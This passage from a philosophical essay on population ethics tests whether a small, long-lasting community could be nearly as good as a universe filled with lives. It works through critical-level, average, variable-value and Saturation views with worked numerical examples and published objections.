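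Their second reply is that the problem need not affect what we choose. If any available outcome has average welfare above c, the best outcome does too, so the tormented core would never be ranked best when CORE was available. That is reassuring in most realistic cases, but if the only options were the tormented core and FILLED with lives at 1, the view would still rank the tormented core higher.

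Blackorby and colleagues also construct a restricted version that avoids both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusions. It applies the usual formula when average welfare is above c, ranks populations by their average when it lies between zero and c, and ranks them by their total when the average is zero or below. Every population in a higher range is better than every population in a lower one. This version is not separable. They prove that, given their basic axioms, no separable view avoids both conclusions, and they would rather keep separability and accept the Sadistic Conclusion.

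Changing the threshold replaces one problem with another. Greaves points out that a low critical level lets huge numbers of nearly worthless lives outweigh excellent ones, while a high level counts the creation of quite good lives as a loss. For example, if the critical level c is 8, adding a life at welfare level 7 makes the world worse.

### Critical ranges

The threshold can be softened by replacing it with a range of levels. One outcome is then at least as good as another only if its value is at least as great at every level in the range. If each outcome does better at some level, the two are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Thornley lists several defenders of such ranges, including Broome, who treats the range as one of indeterminacy.

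If the critical levels range from 0 to 4 and everyone has welfare 10, FILLED is better than CORE at every level, and CORE still has 10⁻¹⁷ of FILLED's value. If they range from 5 to 15, FILLED is better at level 5 (5 × 10³⁰ against 5 × 10¹³), but at level 15 both values are negative and CORE is better. The two futures are then incomparable, and so are CORE and extinction. Someone who thinks creating ordinary good lives is neutral can therefore deny that a small core is worse than a filled universe, but must also deny that it is better than extinction.

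Enhancing the core's members would make the core better than FILLED at every critical level from 5 to 15 only if each member's welfare reached about 5 × 10¹⁷.

A range also weakens the Sadistic Conclusion. With a range from 0 to 4, the tormented core is no longer better than FILLED with lives at 1, because the two are incomparable. Many people will still want to say that the tormented core is worse.

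Broome's main objection is that this kind of neutrality is "greedy". Suppose that critical levels range from 0 to 4 and a plan would reduce everyone in CORE from 10 to −100 while creating 10³⁰ other people at welfare 1. The harm to the core is bad and the additions are supposed to be neutral, so the plan should be bad overall. But at level 0 it is worth almost 10³⁰, far more than leaving CORE alone, and at level 4 it is worth less than −10³⁰. The plan is therefore incomparable with CORE, so adding supposedly neutral lives has cancelled out the harm to ten trillion good ones.

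Thornley proves that every critical-range view has implications of this kind, wherever the range lies. Some defenders accept them. Rabinowicz argues in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009) that the intuition can survive Broome's criticisms if we interpret it correctly. Arrhenius doubts that incomparability offers a good escape for anyone who thinks only welfare matters. If we can compare one person's welfare with another's, it is unclear why a population with very high welfare should be incomparable with one whose members have lives barely worth living.

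## The average view, on which only welfare per life counts

The average view divides total welfare by the number of people who ever live:

V = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) ÷ N = Q

A new life makes an outcome better if its welfare is above the average of all other lives, and worse if it is below. This resembles the critical-level view, except that the threshold moves as the population changes.

If CORE and FILLED were complete histories, with nobody before them, each would have a value of 10, so they would be equally good. A history containing one person at welfare 10 would be just as good as either, and a single life at 10.01 would be better than 10³⁰ lives at 10. A tiny core's size would therefore not count against it, but the comparison changes once we include the people who have already lived.

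### The case for averaging

Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, points out that a huge total may come from splendid lives or from a vast number of lives barely worth living, whereas a very high average means that many people must be living great lives. Grill adds that to many of us the number of future people doesn't seem important, as long as there are enough for rich and varied lives and the population continues through time. A core of a million people might well meet both conditions, though the average view requires neither, since one person with high enough welfare would be sufficient.

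The best-known argument for the view comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In it, a self-interested person must choose between societies without knowing which member they will be, and has an equal chance of being each one. Their expected welfare in a society is its average welfare, so they will choose the society with the highest average. John Rawls used a similar device, the "original position", but according to Pomona College's *Rawls on utilitarianism*, he thought the people in it would prefer his two principles of justice to the average principle.

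Harsanyi's argument favours the average only if the chooser is certain to exist. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, says the result depends on "the risky existential question", which is what a chance of non-existence is worth to an individual. Suppose the chooser might be any of 10³⁰ possible people and non-existence counts as welfare 0. The chooser's expected welfare is then 10 in FILLED. In CORE, the chance of existing is one in 10¹⁷, so expected welfare is 10⁻¹⁶. This chooser ranks outcomes by total welfare. Thomas finds that some answers to the risky existential question lead to generalised versions of the total view. A defender of averaging therefore has to explain why the lottery should exclude merely possible people.

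Another dispute is whether the utilities in Harsanyi's argument measure well-being. They are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, numbers that represent a person's preferences between gambles. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves (2017) describes Amartya Sen and John Weymark's objection that nothing connects these numbers to well-being. Greaves defends Harsanyi, arguing that "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning of its own that the utilities could fail to match.

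The view has few adherents. Tarsney and Thomas name Harsanyi, Garrett Hardin and Michael Pressman, and say that Mill can also be read this way. In *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism* (2015), Pressman acknowledges a near consensus that the view is absurd, but argues that in a field where seemingly every theory has unpalatable implications, we should endorse it anyway.

### How large a core must be

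Suppose that N people with average welfare b exist whatever we do, and that we add n people with average welfare u. The average was b and becomes (Nb + nu) ÷ (N + n), so it rises by:

gain = n(u − b) ÷ (N + n)

The gain in average welfare is the gap between new and old welfare, u − b, multiplied by the new people's share of everyone who ever lives, n ÷ (N + n). A larger new population can increase that share, but never above 1.

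In the worked case, N is 1.2 × 10¹¹ past humans and b is 5. The table shows what cores of various sizes achieve if their members have welfare 10.

| Future | Lives added | Final average | Share of FILLED's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people for 10,000 years | 10⁵ | 5.000004 | 0.00008% |
| 12,000 people for a billion years | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 7.5 | 50% |
| 108,000 people for a billion years | 1.08 × 10¹² | 9.5 | 90% |
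| CORE | 10¹³ | 9.94 | 99% |
| FILLED | 10³⁰ | almost 10 | 100% |

CORE gets about 99 per cent of the gain with one part in 10¹⁷ of the people. To reach 90 per cent, a core needs nine times as many lives as there have been so far, or about 108,000 people at a time for a billion years. If Random Lives is right that only 66 billion humans have lived so far, about 59,000 at a time would be enough. These percentages do not depend on how well past people lived, as long as their average welfare was below 10.

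But a very small or short-lived core does badly. A community of 1,000 people that lasts for 10,000 years barely changes the average, because its 100,000 lives are few compared with the billions already lived. A community of that size would need to last 108 billion years to reach 90 per cent.

A small increase in welfare per life can also make up for a huge difference in population. If CORE's members had welfare of just over 10.06 instead of 10, CORE would have a higher average than FILLED. On the total view, they would need welfare of 10¹⁸ to offset FILLED's larger population.

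### Animals and life elsewhere

These figures leave out animals, but if a mouse or a fish has welfare, its life counts toward the average too. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives at least 5 × 10²⁰.

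Both numbers are deliberately low. In *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, Tarsney (2021) assumes higher death rates, because most wild animals die young, and estimates 6.6 × 10¹⁸ mammals and 5 × 10²² vertebrates.

Perhaps a mouse should count for less than a human. Tarsney and Thomas consider a weight of one fiftieth, which Shelly Kagan has suggested for mice, and find that it reduces the mammal total to about 10¹⁶. Weighting animals by both lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces the total to about 10¹³. They object that such weights seem to conflict with impartiality, but the choice of weights makes an enormous difference to the size of the core.

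| Background population | Size | CORE's share of FILLED's gain | People at a time needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past humans | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 0.99 | 108,000 |
| Mammals, weighted by neurons and lifespan | 10¹³ | 0.5 | 9 million |
| Mammals, each counted as 1/50 | 10¹⁶ | 0.001 | 9 billion |
| Mammals, counted equally | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 590 billion |
| Vertebrates, counted equally | 5 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 450 trillion |
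| 100 distant civilizations like FILLED | 10³² | 10⁻¹⁷ | 9 × 10²² |

If past mammals count equally and their average welfare is about zero, CORE raises the average from 0 to only 0.00015, while FILLED raises it almost to 10. So anyone who defends a small core on the average view has to believe that most animals either have no welfare or have lives that count for very little.

The table's last row is much more speculative. Tarsney and Thomas note that the universe appears to be at least 100 times larger than the part we could ever reach. So if life arises independently in many places, at least 99 per cent of that life should be beyond our influence. A hundred unreachable civilizations, each with as many people as FILLED, would reduce CORE's share of the gain to 10⁻¹⁷, the same as its share on the total view.

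### Why averaging becomes adding in a large world

Tarsney and Thomas prove a result that explains this agreement. When the background population is far larger than any population we could add, the average view converges with a critical-level view whose critical level is the background's average welfare, b. The numerator of the gain formula, n(u − b), is the value that this critical-level view gives to the new population. The average view divides that value by N + n, which is practically the same for every option when the background is so large, so the division has almost no effect on how the options rank.

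They distinguish two kinds of convergence. In ordinal convergence, the views agree on which option is better, while in cardinal convergence they also agree on how much better. Ordinal convergence can require a much smaller background. Suppose that CORE's members have welfare 20, FILLED's have 10, and the background average is zero. On the average view, CORE is better if the background contains fewer than about 10¹³ lives, and FILLED is better if it contains more. With 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals in the background, CORE's members would each need welfare of about 660,000 for CORE to match FILLED. But the two views agree on the size of FILLED's advantage only when the background is much larger than FILLED's 10³⁰ lives.

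Tarsney and Thomas apply the result to the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent a large future population from existing. In their example, ten billion people are alive with average welfare 1, and a future population of 10¹⁷ people with average welfare 2 has a 50 per cent chance of never existing. The background population has average welfare zero. On the average view, with no background population, each living person should give up two billionths of a unit of welfare to reduce the risk by one in a billion. The figure rises to four millionths with a background of 10¹³, and to about 0.02, or 2 per cent of everyone's welfare, with a background of 10²⁰. The critical-level view also gives 0.02. An average utilitarian who counts past vertebrates should therefore be about as concerned about the size of the future as someone who adds up welfare across lives.

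The average view may inherit an unattractive threshold. Tarsney and Thomas think it plausible that wild animals have slightly negative welfare on average. If the background average were −2, adding people with miserable lives, at −1, would make the world better. A core of ten trillion such people would be better than extinction, and a universe filled with them would be better still. If the background average is instead positive, the view implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

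Outsiders could also manipulate the threshold. Tarsney and Thomas imagine average utilitarians in our galaxy and total utilitarians in Andromeda. The Andromedans create an astronomical number of small animals with bland lives whose welfare is near zero, and send our galaxy the evidence. The average utilitarians must then act much as total utilitarians would, because almost any good life now exceeds the average. Tarsney and Thomas do not give this objection much weight, since nearly every agent can be exploited somehow.

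### Leaving the past out

An average utilitarian might avoid these results by counting only lives that our choices could still affect. CORE and FILLED would then tie at 10 again, and even a very small core would be as good as a filled universe. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this means giving up the idea that we should make the world as a whole better, and that it is hard to see why improving only our own part of the future should matter if the world as a whole gets worse.

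It also sets people who share the same theory against each other. Suppose Ann acts first and must create either one person at welfare 0, who will die before Ben acts, or one person at −1, who will live later. Ben will then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that life and creates the one person at 6, which gives an average of 3 by Ann's count. If she creates the person at −1, Ben must count that life and creates the three people at 5, which gives an average of 3.5. Ann therefore creates the person at −1, although both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which averages 3.75 by Ann's count and 5 by Ben's.

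Finally, the future has its own background population. Most of our choices will hardly affect how many wild animals live at each level of welfare over the next century, and Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 10¹² of those animals will be mammals. If that rate held for CORE's billion years, Earth would have about 10¹⁹ wild mammals over that time, far more than the core's ten trillion people.

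### The Egyptology objection

The average view makes the ranking of possible futures depend on how well past people lived. Jeff McMahan raised this objection in 1981, and Parfit later illustrated it with Egyptology. Suppose historians discovered that past humans had an average welfare of 12 rather than 5. In the worked case, CORE would then lower the average to about 10.02 and FILLED would lower it to 10. Extinction would become the best outcome, with CORE second and FILLED last, although nothing about the future had changed.

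*Average Utilitarianisms* (Hurka 1982) gives a starker example. People have so far enjoyed 100,000 units of happiness per life, on a scale where the best lives today reach 1,000. Then the climate changes, winter disappears, and future lives will contain only 90,000 units. On the average view, this species should stop having children and die out. Greaves asks how, in such cases, adding people can make things worse if they are glad to be alive and hurt nobody.

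Counting animals weakens the Egyptian version of the objection without removing the problem. Past humans make up only about one part in four billion of a background of 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates, so learning how well ancient Egyptians lived could hardly change our estimate of the average. Whether it is good to have a child would instead depend on how well prehistoric fish lived.

A more promising reply is to take averages within shorter periods. Hurka calls the usual theory A1 and contrasts it with A2, which averages happiness across everyone alive at each moment and then adds up those averages over time. On A2, the past adds the same amount to every option, so it cannot affect the choice. A life with welfare 10 over 100 years provides 0.1 a year. CORE and FILLED therefore both score 0.1 a year for a billion years, or 10⁸, if nobody else is alive at the time. The community of 1,000 that lasts for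 10,000 years scores 1,000. The score depends heavily on how long a population survives and not at all on its size.

A2 has the terrible implication that killing a happy person can make the world better. If almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year and one person enjoys 900, killing that person raises the average at every later moment. A1 avoids this because the person killed still counts in the average, and their death only reduces the happiness in their life. Hurka also asks why we should average across people but add across times. Theories that average across both are consistent on this point but have other alarming implications. On one of them, we should end a person's life if they have enjoyed 1,000 units a year but can expect only 900 from now on.

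Grill tries to keep the advantages of both theories by averaging the lifetime welfare of everyone born in a given year and adding up the yearly averages:

V = a₁ + a₂ + … + a_T

Here a₁ is the average for the first year's births, and so on. Dying early usually lowers a person's lifetime welfare, so the view no longer favours killing people who are below average. In the worked case, CORE and FILLED each score 10 for every year of births, or 10¹⁰ over a billion years. Grill's view is therefore even more favourable to the core than the ordinary average view, and past humans and animals do not affect the comparison. One birth a year at the same level of welfare would score just as well, and Grill accepts that the objection about very small populations remains. Adding across time also brings back a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, because a population with lives at 0.01 would be better than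 FILLED if it lasted more than a trillion years.

Tarsney and colleagues argue that the Egyptology objection also arises among people born at the same time. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would have to take account of the Egyptians across the Atlantic, and a couple today might have reason to avoid having a child in a year when cicadas hatch. Distant aliens would also matter. According to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about whether distant births happen in the same year, so the value of a population could depend on who is measuring it.

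Their most damaging case involves three people. In the first outcome, two people with welfare 21 and 31 are born in period 1 and one with welfare 11 in period 2. The averages are 26 and 11, for a sum of 37. In the second outcome, everyone is worse off by 1, and the person who had 21 is born in period 2 instead. The averages are 30 and 15, for a sum of 45. Grill's view ranks the second outcome higher although it is worse for all three people. Preferring the second outcome would be strange even if a person could not have been born in a different period. The ordinary average and total views both rank the first outcome higher.

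### Solipsism and small populations

Averaging also causes trouble when we do not know how many people there are. Solipsism is the hypothesis that only I exist and everyone else is imaginary. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* describes Ava, an average utilitarian who gives solipsism a one-in-a-billion chance. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units to each of a thousand others. If the others are real, the world contains 10¹⁸ beings with welfare, so giving raises the average by 10⁶ ÷ 10¹⁸ = 10⁻¹². If solipsism is true, taking the unit raises the average by one. Multiplying by the probability of solipsism gives an expected gain of 10⁻⁹, a thousand times more than from giving. To maximise expected value, Ava should therefore be selfish, though she is almost certain that giving would produce a million times as much welfare.

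The paper argues that a figure lower than one in a billion would be immodest, given how little we know about basic metaphysics. In an informal social media poll of 32 people, the median answer among those who gave a single figure was one in a hundred.

The problem also arises with ordinary probabilities, so telling Ava to ignore tiny ones would not solve it. Suppose someone gives FILLED a 99 per cent chance and CORE 1 per cent. If we count only humans, a given benefit to one person raises the average about 10¹⁷ times as much in CORE's world as in FILLED's. Weighted by these probabilities, the benefit in CORE's world still matters about 10¹⁵ times as much. This person should therefore plan almost entirely for the small population that they do not expect, unless they could do vastly more good in the large one.

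Another reply is that my own existence is evidence that many people exist (the self-indication assumption). If we weight each hypothesis by the number of observers it contains, solipsism becomes 10¹⁸ times less likely relative to Ava's other hypothesis, and she should be generous after all. But the same weighting also makes ever larger worlds more likely, including infinite ones, where it is unclear how to define an average.

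A third option is to change the rule for choosing under risk. Thomas has suggested dividing expected total welfare by expected population size, which gives solipsism no special influence. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* illustrates a problem with this rule using two gambles on a coin toss. The first gamble produces one person at welfare 10 on heads and nine people at 20 on tails. The second produces nine people at 11 on heads and one person at 21 on tails. The second gamble gives the higher average whichever way the coin lands, but Thomas's rule scores the first at 19 and the second at 12.

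## Bounded views, on which added lives count for less and less

On the total view, an extra life has the same value however many others there are, and on the average view, the number of lives has no value in itself. Variable-value theories fall between the two. In *Value and population size*, Hurka (1983) starts from the idea that population growth has more value when there are few people than when there are many, even apart from its effects on existing people. An eleventh person seems to add more to the world than someone born after a hundred billion others.

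Greaves gives the general form of such a theory. We multiply average welfare by a function of population size that rises steeply at first and then flattens out towards a ceiling. One simple version is:

V = Q × N ÷ (N + K)

V is the value of the outcome, Q is average welfare, N is the number of lives, and K is the population at which V is half its upper limit for that average. If N is far smaller than K, V is close to N × Q ÷ K, which ranks populations by total welfare. If N is far larger than K, V is close to Q, as on the average view. The limit applies only to the value gained by adding lives, so doubling everyone's welfare still doubles V.

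Ng (1989), in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, called a theory of this kind Theory X′. Parfit had hoped for a "Theory X" that would meet all his requirements, but Ng showed that none exists, using principles much like those in Huemer's argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. Theory X′ gives up the principle that adding good lives never makes an outcome worse. Ng did not adopt it and favoured the total view for impartial comparisons.

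### How the answer depends on K

A population needs N = sK ÷ (1 − s) lives to reach a share s of the ceiling, which is 9K lives for 90 per cent and 99K for 99 per cent. The table covers only future lives, all at welfare 10, and its last column assumes the population lasts a billion years.

| K | CORE's share of the ceiling | FILLED's share | People at a time needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 0.999 | almost 1 | 9,000 |
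| 10¹² | 0.91 | almost 1 | 900,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.01 | almost 1 | 900 million |
| 10²⁰ | 10⁻⁷ | almost 1 | 90 trillion |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.5 | 9 × 10²³ |

If K is a trillion, a million people at a time are nearly enough, giving the core a share of 91 per cent. Doubling their number would raise that share only to 95 per cent, but raising their welfare from 10 to 11 would make CORE as good as FILLED. If K is 10¹⁵, the same million people at a time would need welfare of 1,010 for CORE to match FILLED.

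A low K also rules out the extreme gambles that are worth taking on the total view. When K is a trillion, a gamble between FILLED and extinction is better than a guarantee of CORE only if the chance of FILLED is at least 91 per cent, whereas on the total view a chance of 10⁻¹⁶ is enough.

The Repugnant Conclusion fails because a population whose members all have welfare 0.01 can never be worth more than 0.01. CORE is worth 9.1 when K is a trillion, so no number of such lives could be better than CORE. But CORE's value falls as K rises. At K = 10¹⁷, it is worth only 0.001, and about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ such lives would be better, close to the 10¹⁶ needed on the total view.

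The formula can also be written as total welfare divided by N + K, which is the average we would get if K extra lives at zero had always existed. A new life therefore makes the outcome better only if its welfare exceeds the outcome's present value, V. This threshold is zero in an empty world, but in CORE, with K at a trillion, it is 9.09, so adding someone at 9 makes the outcome worse. The view also implies the Sadistic Conclusion, since adding a trillion people at 5 to CORE lowers its value to 8.75, while adding ten billion people at −10 lowers it to 9.07.

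Greaves describes one theory that avoids this threshold, Theodore Sider's Geometrism, which Sider offered only as a counterexample. It ranks happy people from best off to worst off and gives each a slightly smaller weight than the one before. Adding a happy person therefore always helps, but the combined contribution of happy people has a limit. Because the best off count most, the theory also implies that it is better for Jim to have a welfare of 100 and Bob 20 than for both to have 60.

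We could also apply the diminishing returns to the people alive at one time and count each generation in full. K would then be a number of contemporaries, and if it were 100,000, CORE would get 91 per cent of the available value in every generation. Parfit seems to have been attracted to a view like this before rejecting it. On this view, the core's size at any moment is unimportant, but its survival is very important.

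### What could fix K

The formula does not determine K, so we have to rely on judgements about particular cases. Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, use the judgement that adding a happy present-day professor to the world, with no effect on anyone else, does not make the world worse. This seems hard to deny, and they ask us to keep believing it even if the future population turns out to be huge and very well off. In their example, past people have welfare 1, the professor has 2, and a trillion future people have 10.

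Adding the professor lowers the average, so an extra life must still be valuable enough to make up for that. On the formula above, this requires K to be at least 3.9 trillion. CORE then reaches at most 72 per cent of the ceiling. Spears and Stefánsson use a different curve, 1 − e^(−N/α), and find that α must be at least 2.35 trillion.

They then test how far their calibrated theory differs from the total view. Suppose that ten billion people have excellent lives and a larger population has lives only 1 per cent as good. On the total view, the larger population is better once it exceeds a trillion. On the calibrated theory, it must exceed 1.3 trillion. On a related theory, which gives less weight to each life the better off it is compared with others, it must exceed 1.13 trillion. Someone who rejects the total view because of such comparisons therefore gains very little by adopting either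 theory.

The test is much more damaging to a small core if the imagined future is larger. Suppose that nearly everyone has welfare 10 and we add one person at 5, the level of past humans in the worked case. Adding this person avoids making things worse only if K is at least the size of the whole population. If the future is CORE, K must be at least 10¹³, and CORE reaches at most half of the ceiling. If the future is FILLED, K must be at least 10³⁰, and CORE's share of the ceiling falls to at most 10⁻¹⁷.

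Other judgements favour a low K. Forethought's solar system of a hundred billion happy people, which *No Easy Eutopia* calls a "common-sense utopia", would contain 10¹⁸ lives if it lasted a billion years. Anyone who thinks this achieves at least half of the possible value needs a K of 10¹⁸ or less, and so must accept that adding a decent life at 5 would make FILLED worse. Even then, CORE might reach only a hundred-thousandth of the ceiling. For CORE to reach 90 per cent of the ceiling, K would have to be about 1.1 trillion or less.

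Spears and Stefánsson mention another response, capping how much one person's welfare can contribute. The cap would weaken their argument, but very large gains for people who are already well off would then have almost no value. That would be a serious problem for anyone hoping to make up for a small population by enhancing its members.

### The Saturation View

With a better explanation of why added lives should count for less, we might be able to work out where the ceiling is. William MacAskill's *The Saturation View* (Forethought, draft of 24 April 2026) presents a theory he developed with Christian Tarsney, in which extra lives matter less because they repeat what already exists. MacAskill and Tarsney are preparing a more polished academic paper.

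MacAskill compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two lives are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. On most theories, Homogeneity is better. Raising everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off member would improve life for almost everyone and produce the same welfare levels as Homogeneity. If only welfare levels matter, Homogeneity is therefore as good as this improved world, and so better than Variety. If digital minds are possible, the choice may become practical, since the most efficient use of resources could be to run one very happy mind again and again.

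The Saturation View gives variety value of its own. MacAskill prefers to apply it to experiences rather than whole lives, and the calculation has four steps:

1. Arrange every possible type of experience on a map, with similar types close together. Types differ in such things as emotional quality, complexity and content. Welfare is not part of the type, so two experiences of the same type can be good to different degrees.
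2. For each experience that occurs, add intensity at its point on the map and at nearby points, in proportion to its welfare.
3. Convert the intensity at each point into illumination, using a saturation function that rises more and more slowly towards a maximum.
4. Add up the illumination across the map. Bad experiences have their own intensity and illumination, which we subtract.

In symbols, if I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the good and bad intensity at point s, φ is the saturation function and C(s) is the most value available at that point, then:

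V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) ds − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) ds

Since the total of C(s) over the whole map is finite, no world can be better than a certain maximum.

MacAskill illustrates this with a three-by-three grid. The centre cell is for experiences with welfare between −0.01 and 0.01, and each of the other eight is for a different type of stronger experience. A strong experience divides its intensity equally among its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally, which makes six cells for a type in the middle of an edge and four for one in a corner. A weak experience affects only the centre cell. The saturation function is x ÷ (x + 1), so an intensity of 1 gives an illumination of 0.5 and an intensity of 3 gives 0.75.

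| Experiences | Total welfare | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One of an edge type, at welfare 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Two copies of it | 12 | 4 |
| Three copies | 18 | 4.5 |
| A million copies | 6 million | just under 6 |
| One each of two opposite edge types, both at 6 | 12 | 5 |
| Vast numbers of all eight strong types | vast | just under 9 |

The first experience gives each of six cells an intensity of 1, so its value is 6 × 0.5 = 3. Adding a copy raises each intensity to 2 and the total value to 6 × ⅔ = 4. Adding an experience of the opposite type instead raises three of those cells to 2 and three empty cells to 1, for a total value of 5. Even if this second type had a welfare of only 3, the total would be 4.3, so a different experience can add more value than a copy of one that is twice as good.

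Weak experiences can never be worth more than 1 in total, because they light only the centre cell. The Repugnant Conclusion therefore fails, and so does Huemer's argument for it. A world of only barely good experiences cannot have all the types of experience found in an excellent world, so the move to world Z loses variety.

This result depends on the assumption that barely good experiences can cover only a small part of the map. MacAskill argues that some experiences, such as creative insight or a sense of the sublime, cannot be just barely good. But a life that combines ecstasy and agony can be barely worth living overall. If experiences are the basic units, a huge population of such "rollercoaster" lives can still be better than an excellent one. MacAskill does not find that version repugnant.

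### How much of the map a core could light

The full theory needs a far larger grid. MacAskill thinks that coming close to the best possible outcome would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, so each one must cover only a tiny part of the grid. If each experience covers at most a fraction τ of the grid, n experiences cover at most nτ.

Suppose τ is 10⁻²⁴ and a hundred-year life contains a billion experiences, or about one every three seconds. CORE then has 10²² experiences, which could reach only 1 per cent of the map even if no two overlapped. FILLED has 10³⁹, more than enough to reach all of it.

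How much of the map's possible value a population achieves also depends on how many copies of an experience it takes to bring one cell halfway to its maximum. MacAskill suggests that this number could be enormous, perhaps 10³⁶. In the next table, the map has 10²⁴ separate cells of equal value, and every experience has the same welfare.

| Future | Share of the maximum if one experience half-fills a cell | Share if it takes 10³⁶ |
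|---|---|---|
| CORE, as varied as possible | 0.5% | 10⁻³⁸ |
| FILLED, as varied as possible | almost 100% | 10⁻²¹ |
| FILLED with copies of one experience | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻²⁴ |

In the middle column, a varied core is far better than a universe full of copies. In the last column, it is worse than the copies by a factor of about 10¹⁴, and its value is 10⁻¹⁷ of the varied FILLED's, exactly as on the total view. The saturation function is almost a straight line when few similar experiences exist, so each one adds nearly its full welfare. MacAskill welcomes this and compares the total view to Newtonian mechanics, which works well except in extreme conditions.

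MacAskill's own judgements point towards the last column. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, he holds that a second identical happy life adds almost as much value as the first. So although the Saturation View gives a reason to prefer a varied core to a uniform one of the same size, the form he favours does little to show that a small core is enough.

It does show that a large population is not enough either. MacAskill points out that a future full of joyful and highly diverse lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all those lives were human-like. Human experience may occupy a small region of the map, and only very different minds could reach the rest. If that region has 1 per cent of the available value, even FILLED could never exceed 1 per cent while its members remained human. A core of radically different beings could do better, but only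 if cells fill up quickly enough for variety to outweigh numbers.

The members of a core might not choose to be so different from one another. MacAskill imagines beings who each look for the best life for themselves and all arrive at the same one. Each choice is reasonable for the individual, but together they leave most possible kinds of life unlived. The group might then have to coordinate to get variety, much as people do to pay for street lighting.

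### Objections to valuing variety

Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. *The reified referent*, a 2026 critique, likewise rejects the idea that a change can improve the world when no individual gains from it. MacAskill replies that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake already accepts such changes. The Saturation View also keeps the principle that a gain for someone is always an improvement, but only for cases where the types of experience stay the same.

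MacAskill's other reply compares the world to a single life. Most of us would choose a long life with many wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even though some moments would be less good. The comparison only partly helps, because nobody lives through all the lives in Variety the way one person lives through all the experiences in a varied life. MacAskill suggests that, morally, perhaps "we are all living one life", but a critic who cares about separate individuals has no reason to agree.

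Infinite worlds raise a different problem. On the total view, a world with infinitely many good and bad lives may have no definite value, while on the Saturation View its value always lies between two finite limits. However, a reader of MacAskill's replies points out that a sufficiently varied infinite universe would already contain every type of experience infinitely many times. Each type would then already add all it could to the universe's value, so nothing we did could improve it, and CORE, FILLED and extinction would all be equally good.

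The draft suggests addressing this by measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. A new happy being would then add an infinitely small amount of value even to a saturated region. This lets us compare our two futures again, but it doesn't help the core. With the function x ÷ (x + 1) and the same mix of experiences, the infinitely small gain is proportional to the number of lives added, so CORE's gain is again 10⁻¹⁷ of FILLED's.

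MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against the view comes from very bad worlds. If suffering saturates as happiness does, then once there is enough suffering, adding more lowers value very little. Suppose that, on the nine-cell grid, 6,000 units of suffering of one edge type already exist. Another 6,000 units would reduce value by only about 0.003. Adding one faintly pleasant experience with welfare 0.005 as well would outweigh that loss, so the combined change would count as an improvement.

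Leaving suffering uncapped would avoid this, but then a tiny chance of enough suffering could outweigh a near-certain utopia. MacAskill replies that any view with a lower bound has similar results when combined with maximising expected value, and that a very distant bound would limit them to extreme cases. A distant bound makes the problem rarer, but most people will think that torturing many more people is much worse, however many are already suffering.

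People also disagree about whether varied suffering is worse than uniform suffering. MacAskill weakly thinks it is, but the view could treat all suffering as one type. *The reified referent* raises the related worry that valuing variety may encourage people to widen the range of good and bad feelings at the expense of stability.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to the whole approach. Following Wilhelm von Humboldt and Mill, it argues that people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways. On this view, variety matters because people need it to find value, rather than as an end in itself. The paper also argues that MacAskill fits the map to existing intuitions and then presents the results as if he had calculated them.

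The second complaint is partly fair. MacAskill says openly that he is using the map as a mathematical structure to produce an attractive theory, and he defends giving barely good experiences a small area partly on the grounds that the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant. Such a map can organise our judgements about small populations but can hardly support them independently. But Cosmos Institute accepts that some futures are much better than others, so it also needs a way to compare them. Its first point is a practical reason for a core to allow many ways of life, but it doesn't establish how many people there should be.

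### Bounding the universe or humanity's contribution

A bound can apply to the value of the whole universe or only to the difference that humanity makes to it. Forethought argues in *No Easy Eutopia* that views of the first kind are approximately linear in practice. The universe is probably so large that everything humanity could do would change it only slightly, and a curve is almost straight over a small enough interval.

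The hundred distant civilizations that made CORE's gain negligible on the average view also make it negligible here, as we would expect from Tarsney and Thomas (2024). If the civilizations' members have welfare 10 and K is a trillion, CORE's gain falls from 91 per cent of FILLED's gain to about 10⁻¹⁷ of it.

If the bound applies only to humanity's contribution, distant civilizations no longer matter and a core may come close to the ceiling. Forethought objects that such a view can rank one option above a second even when the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value. On this view, it matters partly that we made the difference, which seems out of place in a ranking of outcomes.

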